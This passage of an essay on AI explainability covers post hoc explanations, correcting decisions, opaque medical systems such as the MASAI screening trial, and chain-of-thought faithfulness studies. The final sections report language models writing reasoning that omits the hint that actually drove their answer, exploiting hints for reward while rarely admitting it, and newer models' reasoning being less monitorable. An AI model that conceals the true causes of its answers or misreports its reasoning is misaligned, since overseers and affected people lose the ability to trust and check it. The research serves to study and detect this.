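| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

As Adebayo and colleagues emphasise, people without a warning never clearly rejected a faulty network. But heat maps and concept scores lowered the faulty network's rating by a point and left the sound network's rating unchanged, which would be of some use to a team that investigates lukewarm ratings. Influential training images lowered both ratings, so they didn't help people tell the networks apart.

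The only group that rejected the faulty network had both a warning and concept scores. These scores measure how much a network's output depends on an idea that the user names, such as "hospital tag", so they can't reveal dependence on an idea the user hasn't thought of. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, from the same year, argues, however, that some post hoc methods may reveal unsuspected faults.

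These results differ from the pneumonia case partly because images differ from tables. The pneumonia records had 46 named columns, so a developer could read through the whole list and come across asthma without having suspected it beforehand. An image has no such list, so the person checking it has to recognise that a highlighted corner contains a tag, and may not see a blurred background as a separate feature.

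A post hoc explanation can contain errors, so Rudin points out that developers who use one have two models to troubleshoot. Even a faithful explanation of a model may be wrong about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) tested LIME and SHAP on simulated data, where the true effect of each feature was known. SHAP divides a prediction among the features that contributed to it. The explanations sometimes got the direction or relative importance of an effect wrong even when the model was accurate, mostly because features were correlated. Wang and colleagues recommend using explanations to suggest hypotheses and testing those hypotheses with other methods, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the markers.

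### Contesting and correcting decisions

Complaints from the people affected also reveal errors. Buijsman argues that a system judged by its outcomes should get credit for how well people can correct it, and that they often need to know the reasons for its decisions to do so. For example, a loan applicant may object that the lender used wrong facts, lacked a relevant fact or reasoned badly from the facts it had.

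To correct a wrong fact, a person mainly needs to see the data. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 entries. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries at random, about 73 percent of questionnaires will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3 percent for a three-question score. So a small model can prevent errors because it needs fewer entries, whether or not anyone understands how it works.

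Buijsman thinks nothing substitutes well for an explanation when someone objects to a system's reasoning. If the applicant accepts every fact in her file, she can't argue against how the lender used those facts until she knows how it used them. Henin and Le Métayer propose letting people suggest a different rule for cases like theirs and test it against the system's rule. Buijsman replies that nobody knows exactly what an opaque system's current rule is, so it's hard to say why the new one would be better.

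This supports giving reasons, but not necessarily using an interpretable model. Even with an opaque model, the lender could give a counterfactual explanation by rerunning the application without the six months when the applicant had no income. If the score rose from 50 to 65 and passed the cut-off, the applicant would know the gap had caused the rejection and could argue that parental leave shouldn't count against her. The explanation may not show how the model would treat other applicants on leave, so it is better suited to correcting one decision than to changing the policy.

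Buijsman says that being able to correct mistakes probably makes a big difference over time, but he gives no measurements. Complaints reveal only some errors. A creditworthy applicant may appeal against a refusal, but a borrower who should have been refused has no reason to complain. Appeals can also overturn correct decisions.

Buijsman concedes that people can diagnose some faults from outputs alone. Once Tesla's software had slowed down for the moon, anyone could guess that it was responding to a round, yellowish light. But a system's reliance on a misleading pattern shows up in its outputs only when the pattern stops holding, as it can with a full moon over the highway or X-rays from another region. The pneumonia model's fault would have shown up in asthmatics sent home without treatment, and a hospital can't ethically create those cases to test a model. Transparency is most valuable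 for faults like this one, which would otherwise be found only after people were hurt.

Finding the cause doesn't always make a repair possible. An expert can redraw the asthma term in an additive model and calculate the effect on every patient. Buijsman notes that developers can do little with a large neural network except retrain it on more or different data. Researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, have isolated parts of a language model that affect particular behaviours. Changing those parts changes the behaviour, but not always as intended, because the parts interact.

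Researchers may be able to read information inside a network without being able to repair the network. Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026), in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, gave TabPFN calculations such as *a* × *b* + *c* and trained simple models to read its internal signals. They could recover the product *a* × *b* from the middle layers. But when they fitted TabPFN separately to many datasets, they couldn't find one way of reading the coefficients that worked for all of them. They didn't try to find or fix a fault. To show that such methods help with repairs, researchers would have to compare them with simpler ones, such as retraining on corrected examples.

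### What a one-time accuracy figure leaves out

An accuracy figure from launch day doesn't show how long a hidden fault will last. If *n* is the number of applications a month, *e* the error rate in the launch test, *f* the extra error rate that the fault causes in use, *T* the number of months the lender uses the model and *D* the number of months before someone repairs the fault, the total number of errors is

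*n* × (*e* × *T* + *f* × *D*)

The launch test measures only *e*. Suppose the two models from the loan example, the opaque one with an error rate of 0.10 and the interpretable one with 0.13, each score 1,000 applications a month for two years without review by officers. Both start with a fault that would add 0.05 to the error rate, but the developer notices it in the interpretable model and removes it before launch. Over the two years, the interpretable model makes 3,120 errors, while the opaque one makes 2,400 plus 50 for every month the fault remains.

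The interpretable model therefore does better only if the fault in the opaque model would have lasted more than about 14 months. If the accuracy gap were one point instead of three, the break-even time would be just under five months. If there were no gap, as in the manhole project, any delay would favour the interpretable model.

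## When is an accurate but unexplained system the better choice?

The opaque loan model was three points more accurate, and the lender should have chosen it if someone would have found its hidden fault within about 14 months. Several philosophers think medicine has many cases where an accurate but unexplained system is the better choice, and that patients suffer when doctors reject one because nobody can explain it. Their objection applies only when the unexplained system is actually more accurate than the explainable one, which is less common with tables of data than with images.

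### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

London compares AI with ordinary medicine. Doctors gave aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium to steady patients' moods without a settled account of why it helps. Doctors have also sometimes hurt people by following theories they did understand. Surgeons used to remove as much breast tissue as they could from women with cancer, because a plausible theory of the disease implied that this would stop it coming back. Doctors learned that the theory was false only through a series of clinical trials.

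London concludes that when doctors know little about the causes of a disease, they should care more about whether a method works than about why it works. In Buijsman's summary, London holds that less accurate systems harm patients by missing diseases in some and sending others for unnecessary tests. London also thinks critics hold AI to a standard that doctors don't meet, since people are not very good at explaining their own decisions.

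London has an answer to the pneumonia case, too. The model that gave asthmatics a low risk correctly predicted who dies under normal care, which is what it could learn from its data. Using it to decide whom to send home would have been a mistake, because nobody had tested it for that decision. London would therefore have regulators approve a system for specific tasks, much as they approve a drug for specific conditions. This is a good policy, but someone has to notice that predicting who dies under normal care is different from deciding who can go without it, and the pneumonia team noticed by reading the model's rules.

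Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, ask what entitles a doctor to believe an output she can't explain. They imagine dose-AI, an opaque system that calculates doses of chemotherapy. On their view, which they call computational reliabilism, she may believe that a dose is right if it came from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They list four signs of such a process:

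- Developers have compared the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- The results don't depend on some quirk of the model.
- Similar systems have a record of successes and failures that people can examine.
- Experts in the field have judged the system sound.

Experts can rule out a system that scores well on a test. Buijsman gives the example of a program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might do well on its test data, but experts know that face shape is not a reliable sign of criminality.

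Durán and Jongsma doubt that transparency could replace these signs. If a second algorithm produces a heat map meant to show how dose-AI works, the doctor needs a reason to trust that algorithm too, and its workings are just as hidden from her. This is a serious problem for post hoc explanations, but it doesn't affect a points score, which needs no second algorithm. Durán and Jongsma also call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that an algorithm is reliable, but claim that reliabilism doesn't require transparency. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that these two claims are hard to reconcile.

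According to Buijsman, Krishnan considers three aims people have in asking for interpretability and argues that each can be met without it. If people want to be justified in believing an output, reliability is enough. If they want to prevent discrimination, they can compare outcomes across groups and correct the biases they find. If they want to know what to do when their judgement conflicts with the system's output, they need only know which features the system used.

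Buijsman rejects the last of these because people in experiments did not rely on AI more appropriately when they saw which features had mattered. The argument about discrimination is stronger, but it depends on measuring the right outcome. The healthcare model that used spending as a stand-in for need could have predicted spending accurately while still underestimating how much care Black patients needed.

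Doctors can accept a reliable output and still disagree about what to do. Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that warns of a dangerous infection in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to be safe. Others would wait for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects. Véliz and colleagues add that an opaque system's recommendation may already include part of such a choice. If the system recommends chemotherapy, the patient can't tell whether the recommendation is based on prioritizing a longer life over avoiding pain.

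### The MASAI trial of breast screening

A trial can measure whether patients do better with an opaque system. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard reading or to reading with the help of Transpara, a commercial AI program. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes Transpara as a convolutional neural network, a type widely used for images, so it is opaque in the sense that matters here.

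Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes. The program also helped the radiologists detect cancers in the images.

The workload of reading the images fell by 44.2 percent, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) presents the final results, which add the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard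 screening* gives the counts behind the rates.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

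Screening with AI found about 29 percent more cancers, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that it reduced interval cancers is weaker than the newspapers suggested. Telegraph India reported a 12 percent reduction, but the uncertainty range runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20 percent more, so the trial shows that AI-supported reading was not much worse by this measure, but not that it was better.

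The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, or 65 more cancers in total. Since the researchers assigned the women at random, the two groups should have started with about the same number. Apart from chance, the extra cases must be cancers that would otherwise have been found after the follow-up ended, or never. Early detection may save lives in the first case but leads to unnecessary treatment in the second.

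Sensitivity doesn't distinguish dangerous cancers from harmless ones, because every cancer found at screening counts as a success. One encouraging sign is that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they began. Sánchez notes that none of MASAI's three analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials can expose overtreatment, because a surgeon who removes a harmless tumour can't see that the operation was unnecessary. MASAI has the right design for this, but its results so far don't answer the question.

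No group of radiologists in MASAI saw explanations of Transpara's scores or used an interpretable program instead. The trial can therefore justify choosing this opaque system over no AI, but it can't show that explanations would have added nothing. It was also limited to one AI system, one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists, according to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*. The paper's first author, Jessie Gommers, said that it doesn't support replacing health professionals with AI.

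The radiologists still looked at every image themselves, and they could examine anything the program flagged. An opaque program can help a great deal with a task like this, because people can check a suspicion once they know where to look.

An accurate AI system may not help patients when doctors have to reason their way to a diagnosis. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors did this with written cases. GPT-4 scored 92 percent on its own. Doctors scored 76 percent when they could consult it and 74 percent when they couldn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A hospital that judged GPT-4 by its own score would have expected a large benefit and got almost none.

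A system that helps doctors can also weaken their skills over time. In a trial with 685 patients, AI raised the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. But in a separate study, also in Sánchez's review, doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before such a system was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of those they did without it once they were used to it. The study had no control group, so something else that changed between the two periods may explain the drop. If doctors do lose skill, a trial that measures only their work with the system won't detect it.

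### A sepsis model that fell short

The reliabilist case for using an unexplained system is only as strong as the evidence that the system is reliable. Epic, an American company that sells software for patient records, supplied hospitals with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested the model, it did far worse than Epic's figures had suggested. Sánchez gives its AUC in that test as 0.63, where guessing would score 0.5. Nobody had noticed during routine use how poorly the model's scores matched patients' real risks.

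This case counts against accepting a developer's accuracy figure in place of an explanation. It counts less against London's position, which calls for independent tests in real conditions, because such a test exposed the failure. The researchers needed the model's scores and the patients' outcomes, but not the reasons for any particular score. An interpretable model could have failed in the same way. For example, a points score fitted to one hospital's patients may predict badly at another, even though every doctor can follow how it is calculated.

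An explanation might have helped doctors suspect the problem sooner, but the validation can't show whether it would have. The validation also doesn't identify the cause. A hospital can decide to stop using the model based on the AUC of 0.63 alone, but a developer who wants to repair it has to find out which inputs led to its errors.

A reliable system can also become unreliable. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that judges how serious a patient's cancer is. A toxic factory has made severe cancer more common in one postcode, so the algorithm is right to favour a serious diagnosis when a scan from there is unclear. Five years later the factory has closed, but the algorithm still recommends surgery for people who no longer need it. A doctor who knew that the algorithm used the postcode could object as soon as the factory closed, while one who saw only the diagnosis would have to wait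 for overtreatment to show up in the figures, where it is hard to see.

Something similar but less dramatic happened with Google's mammography system. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* first tested it on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. It caught 54.1 percent of cancers, compared with 43.7 percent for the first radiologist to read each image, though it cleared slightly fewer healthy women. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. The new cases differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to reset the score at which the system flagged a mammogram. They found the problem by monitoring the system and could correct it without explaining any individual score.

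The software can change, as well as the patients. MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of an AI model for reading mammograms, and found that the newer one gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1 percent. If only examinations with the top score go to a second radiologist, a new version also changes which women get a second reading, and a trial of the old version hasn't tested that arrangement. Using London's own example, Véliz and colleagues argue that aspirin works the same way every year, whereas people keep changing their algorithms.

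In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote takes a position between London and London's critics. He thinks opacity in medical AI is a problem to the extent that it stops people from ensuring that a model works for new patients or from making good decisions with it. On this view, the Google system's opacity did little harm because monitoring was enough, but in the factory example opacity could do a lot of harm.

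### Weather forecasts and formal proofs

Monitoring works best when predictions can be checked quickly. In 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a machine-learned model alongside its traditional one. The traditional model uses the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change. The new one has learned from records of past weather how the atmosphere tends to change, and nobody can find a physical reason for its forecast by examining its weights. But when it predicts rain for the next day, forecasters know within a day or so whether it was right. They can compare the two models every day, in every region, and go back to the old one wherever the new one does worse.

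Rare events are the exception, because a model with an excellent record on ordinary days may still be poor at predicting storms stronger than any in its training data, and there will be few such storms to test it on. Forecasters who still have a physical model can at least see when the two models' forecasts differ.

A weather service would know within days that its model's error rate had risen from 10 to 15 percent, but the lender would take much longer. To have an 80 percent chance of noticing the rise, it would need to know the outcomes of a little over 300 applications. With 1,000 applications a month, it receives that many in about ten days. But if borrowers who default typically take two years to do so, the lender would wait about two years for the evidence, and by then a fault that causes 50 extra errors a month would have caused 1,200. That delay is longer than the 14 months after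 which the opaque model stops being the better choice.

Mathematics has formal proof checking, which is better than quick feedback. A language model's proof may contain a mistake anywhere, and the model's account of how it found the proof doesn't help. But if the proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a small program can check that every step follows from earlier ones. If the proof passes, the theorem is true as stated, regardless of who or what wrote the proof. A model that is wrong 99 times in 100 would still be useful, because the checker would reject the 99 failures.

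A formal proof establishes only its formal statement, which can differ subtly from the claim that interests mathematicians. Someone still has to read the definitions and confirm that they mean what they should. A computer can't check a proof in ordinary prose until someone formalises it. Until then, other mathematicians have to read it line by line, and an error may survive for a long time if the argument is long or the subject obscure.

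Few of the decisions in the debate about explanations can be replayed to see how a different choice would have turned out. A doctor, for instance, can't rerun a patient's illness with a different treatment.

### When people adapt to the rule

Leaving a system unexplained may also make it more accurate. Lipton notes that applicants who know what a credit score rewards can game it, for example by opening extra accounts. FICO and the credit bureau Experian admit that people can manipulate their scores, and offer guides to improving them. Lipton warns that such gaming may destroy the score's power to predict who will repay.

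A small model shows when disclosure does damage. Suppose the lender's rule refuses *G* applicants who would have repaid and *B* who would have defaulted. The lender publishes the rule, and a share *s* of both groups change enough to pass. Of the would-be defaulters who do so, a share *q* really have become able to repay. The number of right decisions then changes by

*s* × (*G* − (1 − *q*) × *B*)

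In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 applicants would repay. The rule approves 720 of them, along with 40 of the 200 who would default, so 880 decisions are right. It refuses 80 applicants who would repay and 160 who would default. Once the rule is disclosed, half of the refused applicants ask for a higher credit limit, which improves their debt ratio on paper. If that is all they do, *q* is zero. The lender gains 40 good borrowers and 80 bad ones, and its right decisions fall to 840, so disclosure lowers accuracy by four percentage points. A better rule loses more accuracy to this kind of gaming, because a larger share of the people it refuses would have defaulted.

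The result reverses if people adapt by really improving. Suppose the applicants pay off debts instead, and three-quarters of the would-be defaulters who do so can now afford the loan. The lender then makes 900 right decisions, 20 more than before disclosure. The break-even value of *q* is one half, above which disclosure makes the lender more accurate than secrecy. The lender can raise *q* by choosing facts that are hard to change without becoming a better risk, such as six months of on-time payments rather than a higher credit limit.

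A lender can keep a points score secret from applicants and still let its officers and auditors read it, so the need for secrecy is not a reason to choose an opaque model over an interpretable one. Secrecy also weakens over time with either kind of model, because applicants and brokers can compare who got loans and work out part of the rule. Whether the lender has a duty to tell applicants the rule is a separate question.

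### When the objection holds

If someone can check every output easily and completely, as with a formal proof, the system needs neither an explanation nor a good track record. Otherwise people have to rely on the record, which must measure the outcome that matters, with people using the system as they will in practice. The patients, equipment and software must stay similar to those in the record. Because these will eventually change, errors must also show up soon enough for someone to act.

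| | Can people check an output before acting on it? | How soon do errors show? | What can change? | What does the record measure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Yes, apart from the meaning of the statement | At once | Nothing that matters | Not needed |
| Weather forecast | No | Within days | The climate, and rare extremes | The weather itself |
| Breast screening | Partly, through further tests | Up to two years for a missed cancer | Machines, software and patients | Cancers found and missed, but not deaths |
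| Loan decision | No | Years, and never for refused applicants | The economy, and applicants' behaviour | Repayment, but only by people who got loans |

London's argument is therefore strong for weather forecasts and fairly strong for breast screening. It is weak for loans, and weaker still because some interpretable models match opaque ones there. His comparison with drugs supports these limits, since regulators don't approve a drug on its maker's word, and doctors keep reporting side effects after it reaches the market.

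Buijsman defends explanations because of their effect on outcomes. He accepts that this argument gives no reason to prefer a less accurate, explainable system if an opaque one still leads to better results after accounting for people who rely on it badly and mistakes that nobody corrects. He doubts that opaque systems will often do better when people must either follow the system's answer or actively disagree with it. MASAI is some evidence that they can, at least for reading images.

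He still prefers to keep an opaque system's output away from the final decision, and he gives several examples. One AI tool for sepsis lists possible diagnoses and the tests that would narrow them down, but never reports whether the patient has sepsis. The doctor decides from the test results, which she understands. In a Swedish breast-screening study, a radiologist and an AI system assessed each woman's images independently, so the AI couldn't influence the radiologist. A flag from either one led to further tests, and this approach caught more cancers with less work.

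He also describes a health insurer that automatically pays claims that its system scores highly. Every other claim goes to an employee who judges it without AI help, so the system never rejects a claim. The lender could likewise approve the highest-scoring applicants automatically and have officers decide the rest from the file alone. A refused applicant could then ask an officer for the reasons. The lender would still have to audit a sample of the automatic approvals, as the insurer does. It would also lose the model's help with the doubtful cases, where its officers may need it most.

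## What if the explanation does not give the real reason for the answer?

Suppose a language model recommends refusing a loan and writes that the applicant's debts are high for her income. This is true, but her file also contains a note that another bank turned her down last month. When the lender deletes the note and runs the application again, the model recommends the loan. An officer who passes on the written reason describes the applicant's finances accurately but misinforms her about why the model recommended refusal.

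### How a right answer can come with the wrong reason

Training usually adjusts a model according to its answers. If the lender's model predicts repayment and the borrower defaults, training changes the weights to make that mistake less likely. It does not compare an explanation with the calculation behind the score, so a model can become more accurate without its explanations becoming more faithful. A post hoc method has to reconstruct the reason after the model has produced its answer. A language model can write its own explanation, but it learned to do so largely from people's descriptions of how people solve problems.

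*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers could compare a model's explanation with its calculation. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The researchers found features inside the network for ordinary addition, alongside something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When they asked the model how it got the answer, its explanation included adding the digits and carrying, but not the lookup table.

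The method it described does prove that the answer is right. An explanation is a claim about how the system reached its answer, a justification is a claim that the answer is correct, and either can be true without the other. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then supports it with textbook medicine. A doctor can check the textbook reasoning against the patient, so it may help her. This kind of support is close to the justifiability that Muralidharan and Savulescu prefer to transparency. Barez and colleagues warn that a convincing justification can make doctors trust the model too much and hide systematic errors that only the real computation would reveal.

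People also make the opposite mistake of treating an explanation of a model as evidence about the world. Wang and colleagues reviewed 181 papers that used SHAP or LIME, most of them outside the leading business journals, and found that about 42.5 percent did this. One paper used a model's explanations to conclude which smartphone features customers prefer. Wang and colleagues suggest training several equally accurate models and comparing their explanations. In their simulations, agreement was a good sign that the explanations had ranked the features' real importance correctly. When the explanations disagree, each may still describe its own model correctly.

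### Rudin's dilemma

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin argues that post hoc explanations of opaque models are either unnecessary or sometimes wrong. Suppose the lender trains a small decision tree to imitate its opaque model and shows officers the tree as the explanation. If the tree always agreed with the model, the lender could replace the model with the tree. If it agrees 90 percent of the time, then for 100 of every 1,000 applications it explains a decision that the model didn't make.

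Those 100 are easy to find, since the lender can run both models and see where they differ. The other 900 may be more troublesome. The tree might refuse people because of their debts and the model because of their postcodes, and the two would still agree on most applicants if people in those postcodes tend to have more debt. Crook and colleagues report that Rudin has the same worry: an explanation can rely on completely different features from the model, and so hide a racial bias.

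In *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for*, the consultants Rozario and Čevora (2023) recall clients who preferred to use the explanation instead of the model because the explanation was simple and tended to confirm what they already believed, although it was much less accurate. This is only an anecdote, but it shows that people may replace a model with an explanation that isn't good enough to replace it.

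The dilemma applies only to explanations that imitate the whole model, and some post hoc explanations don't. A counterfactual such as "approved if income were 3,000 higher" can be exactly true of the model but can't replace it, because it covers only one applicant. It also leaves a lot out, but Crook and colleagues argue that an incomplete explanation can be enough to expose a fault, and that a complete one may hide the fault in detail.

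Crook and colleagues also think Rudin is too quick to dismiss methods that use a network's internal structure, since researchers can test whether these are faithful. They cite a test for heat maps that Adebayo and colleagues published in 2018. The researcher makes a heat map for a trained network, replaces the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and makes the map again. The scrambled network can no longer recognise anything, so if the first map showed what the network had learned, the second should look very different. If the two look much the same, the first map was mostly showing something about the picture, such as the edges of objects. In a second version of the test, the researcher compares the map with one from a network trained on shuffled labels.

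Simple gradient maps, which show how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, passed. Grad-CAM, which highlights broader regions, also passed. Guided Backpropagation failed. Not all such methods are unfaithful, then, and a developer has a reason to prefer some over others.

But passing such a test shows only that a map depends on the learned weights, not that it describes their effect correctly. In the later experiments with hospital tags, heat maps often highlighted the tag even when the network had never learned to use it. Rudin also points out that, for the same picture, the map for the answer "wolf" can look almost the same as the map for "flute". Such a map may correctly show which part of the picture mattered, but it does little to explain why the network chose one answer over the other.

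Rozario and Čevora note that common explanation methods disagree about which features matter most, and sometimes about whether a feature raised or lowered the output. A developer could also try several methods and present one that didn't reveal a bias, a practice known as fair-washing. An auditor should therefore ask which other methods the developer tried.

### The hint experiment

To test the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, often called its chain of thought, researchers plant a cause they know about and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 models whose weights are public:

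1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a Stanford professor's opinion.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changes to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The score is the share of the cases kept in step 3 that pass step 4.

Turpin and colleagues introduced an early version in 2023. Barez and colleagues report that Turpin's team reordered the answer options so that the correct one was always in the same position, for example B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked up the pattern, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent when it pointed to wrong answers. The models wrote detailed reasons for those answers and never mentioned the ordering.

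Many people hoped that newer models trained to reason at length before answering would do better. In 2025, Anthropic tested two of them with six kinds of hint. Barez and colleagues report that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. Young reports that in the same study, when reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

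Young's rates were much higher, from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's study. Young thinks this is likely because his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since, and his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. None of these would mean the reasoning had become more faithful in ordinary use.

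The scoring method alone makes a large difference. Young scored the same 10,276 cases by two methods. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program accepted any reasoning that contained certain key phrases, such as "the professor believes", and three other language models voted on the rest.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to key phrases and vote |
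|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contain it | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got it through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Models appear to acknowledge the professor's opinion less than most other hints or more than any other, depending on how acknowledgement is measured. A model may write that the professor believes C, then argue for C as if it had reached that answer independently. A search for key phrases counts this as an acknowledgement, but a judge looking for signs that the answer depended on the hint may not.

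The score also doesn't measure how often hints change a model's answers. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 68.3 percent of the hints that changed its answer and Seed-1.6-Flash only 39.7 percent, but hints changed Qwen's answers twice as often. A rough calculation from Young's figures suggests that, for both models, hints changed the answer without being acknowledged on about 14 percent of hinted questions. A lender that wants to know how many of its decisions have a hidden cause would find the two models about equally bad.

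Users may see even less than these figures suggest, because many products show them only the final answer. A cruder keyword search found the hint mentioned in about 87.5 percent of the models' reasoning and 28.6 percent of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero.

In most of these tests, the hint is in the question itself, but a deployed system often finds information elsewhere, for example by opening an applicant's file. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Each model also received a cue about someone's preferences, such as their politics, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The cue was either a plain summary or raw material,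 such as browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference.

Gema and colleagues checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to the cue, a stricter standard than mentioning the cue. Among answers that followed the cue, this decision appeared less often in every model's reasoning when the cue came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, with a gap of 8 to 77 percentage points. It also appeared less often when the model had to infer the cue. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap between the tool and the user's message. Scoring with a second judge model produced higher rates for every model, so the absolute rates are uncertain, but the main findings held. A lender that tested its system only with hints typed into the question could therefore overestimate how much the reasoning would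 reveal about a note in a file.

Newer models don't necessarily make this easier. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's, meaning that it was less useful for detecting misconduct.

### Is reasoning unfaithful if it leaves out the hint?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) think researchers have drawn too strong a conclusion from the hint experiment. A network does many things at once, and a short text has to leave most of them out, so they think reasoning that omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful.

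Researchers gave hints to three small models. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning failed the hint test at least 80 percent of the time. The researchers then ran two other tests on the reasoning that failed. One replaces all the reasoning with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. The other trains the model to forget a single step and checks whether its answer changes. Many of the failures passed. For one model, at least half of the reasoning that could be given the second test passed it, whatever the task or hint.

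They also measured how much of the hint's effect passed through the written reasoning. Let *q* be the plain question and *q_h* the question with a hint. Let *r* be the reasoning the model wrote for *q*, and *r_h* the reasoning it wrote for *q_h* without mentioning the hint. If *p* is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, then

direct effect = *p*(*q_h*, *r*) − *p*(*q*, *r*)

indirect effect = *p*(*q*, *r_h*) − *p*(*q*, *r*)

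In the second line, the model gets the reasoning that the hint produced, but not the hint itself. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was significant for all three models on every task, so the reasoning was helping to produce the answer and wasn't just added afterwards.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the reasoning does nothing, but it doesn't help the refused applicant much. The other bank's note might lead the model to write a one-sided argument about her debts, and that argument might then lead it to refuse her. The argument would affect the decision, but she still wouldn't know about the note.

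Zaman and Srivastava's argument from repeated sampling is weaker. They had each model answer the same question many times and counted how often at least one of several attempts mentioned the hint. With the professor's opinion, one model got close to 90 percent in 16 attempts. They take the steady rise as a sign that the model's reasoning reflects the hint every time but doesn't always mention it, and say that faithfulness occurring at random wouldn't produce it. But it would. If each attempt independently mentions the hint with probability *m*, the chance of at least one mention in *k* attempts is

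1 − (1 − *m*)^*k*

With *m* = 0.13 and *k* = 16, that is 89 percent. For other hints the curve stayed nearly flat, which is what a value of *m* close to zero would produce. In any case, an officer normally reads one explanation and not 16. (Zaman and Srivastava also admit that the model they used to detect mentions was poor: only 36 percent of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31 percent of the real ones. The results of their two other tests held up when they kept only reasoning without any of the hint's words.)

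Much of the disagreement is about what makes reasoning faithful. Barez and colleagues have four requirements: each step should affect the answer, the answer should depend on the reasoning, the reasoning should include every important cause, and the reasoning should be sound. They are less strict about soundness, because a model can reason badly, and a faithful account would then contain the same mistakes. The hint experiment mainly tests whether the reasoning includes an important cause, while the test with three dots checks whether the answer depends on the reasoning, so a text can pass either test and fail the other.

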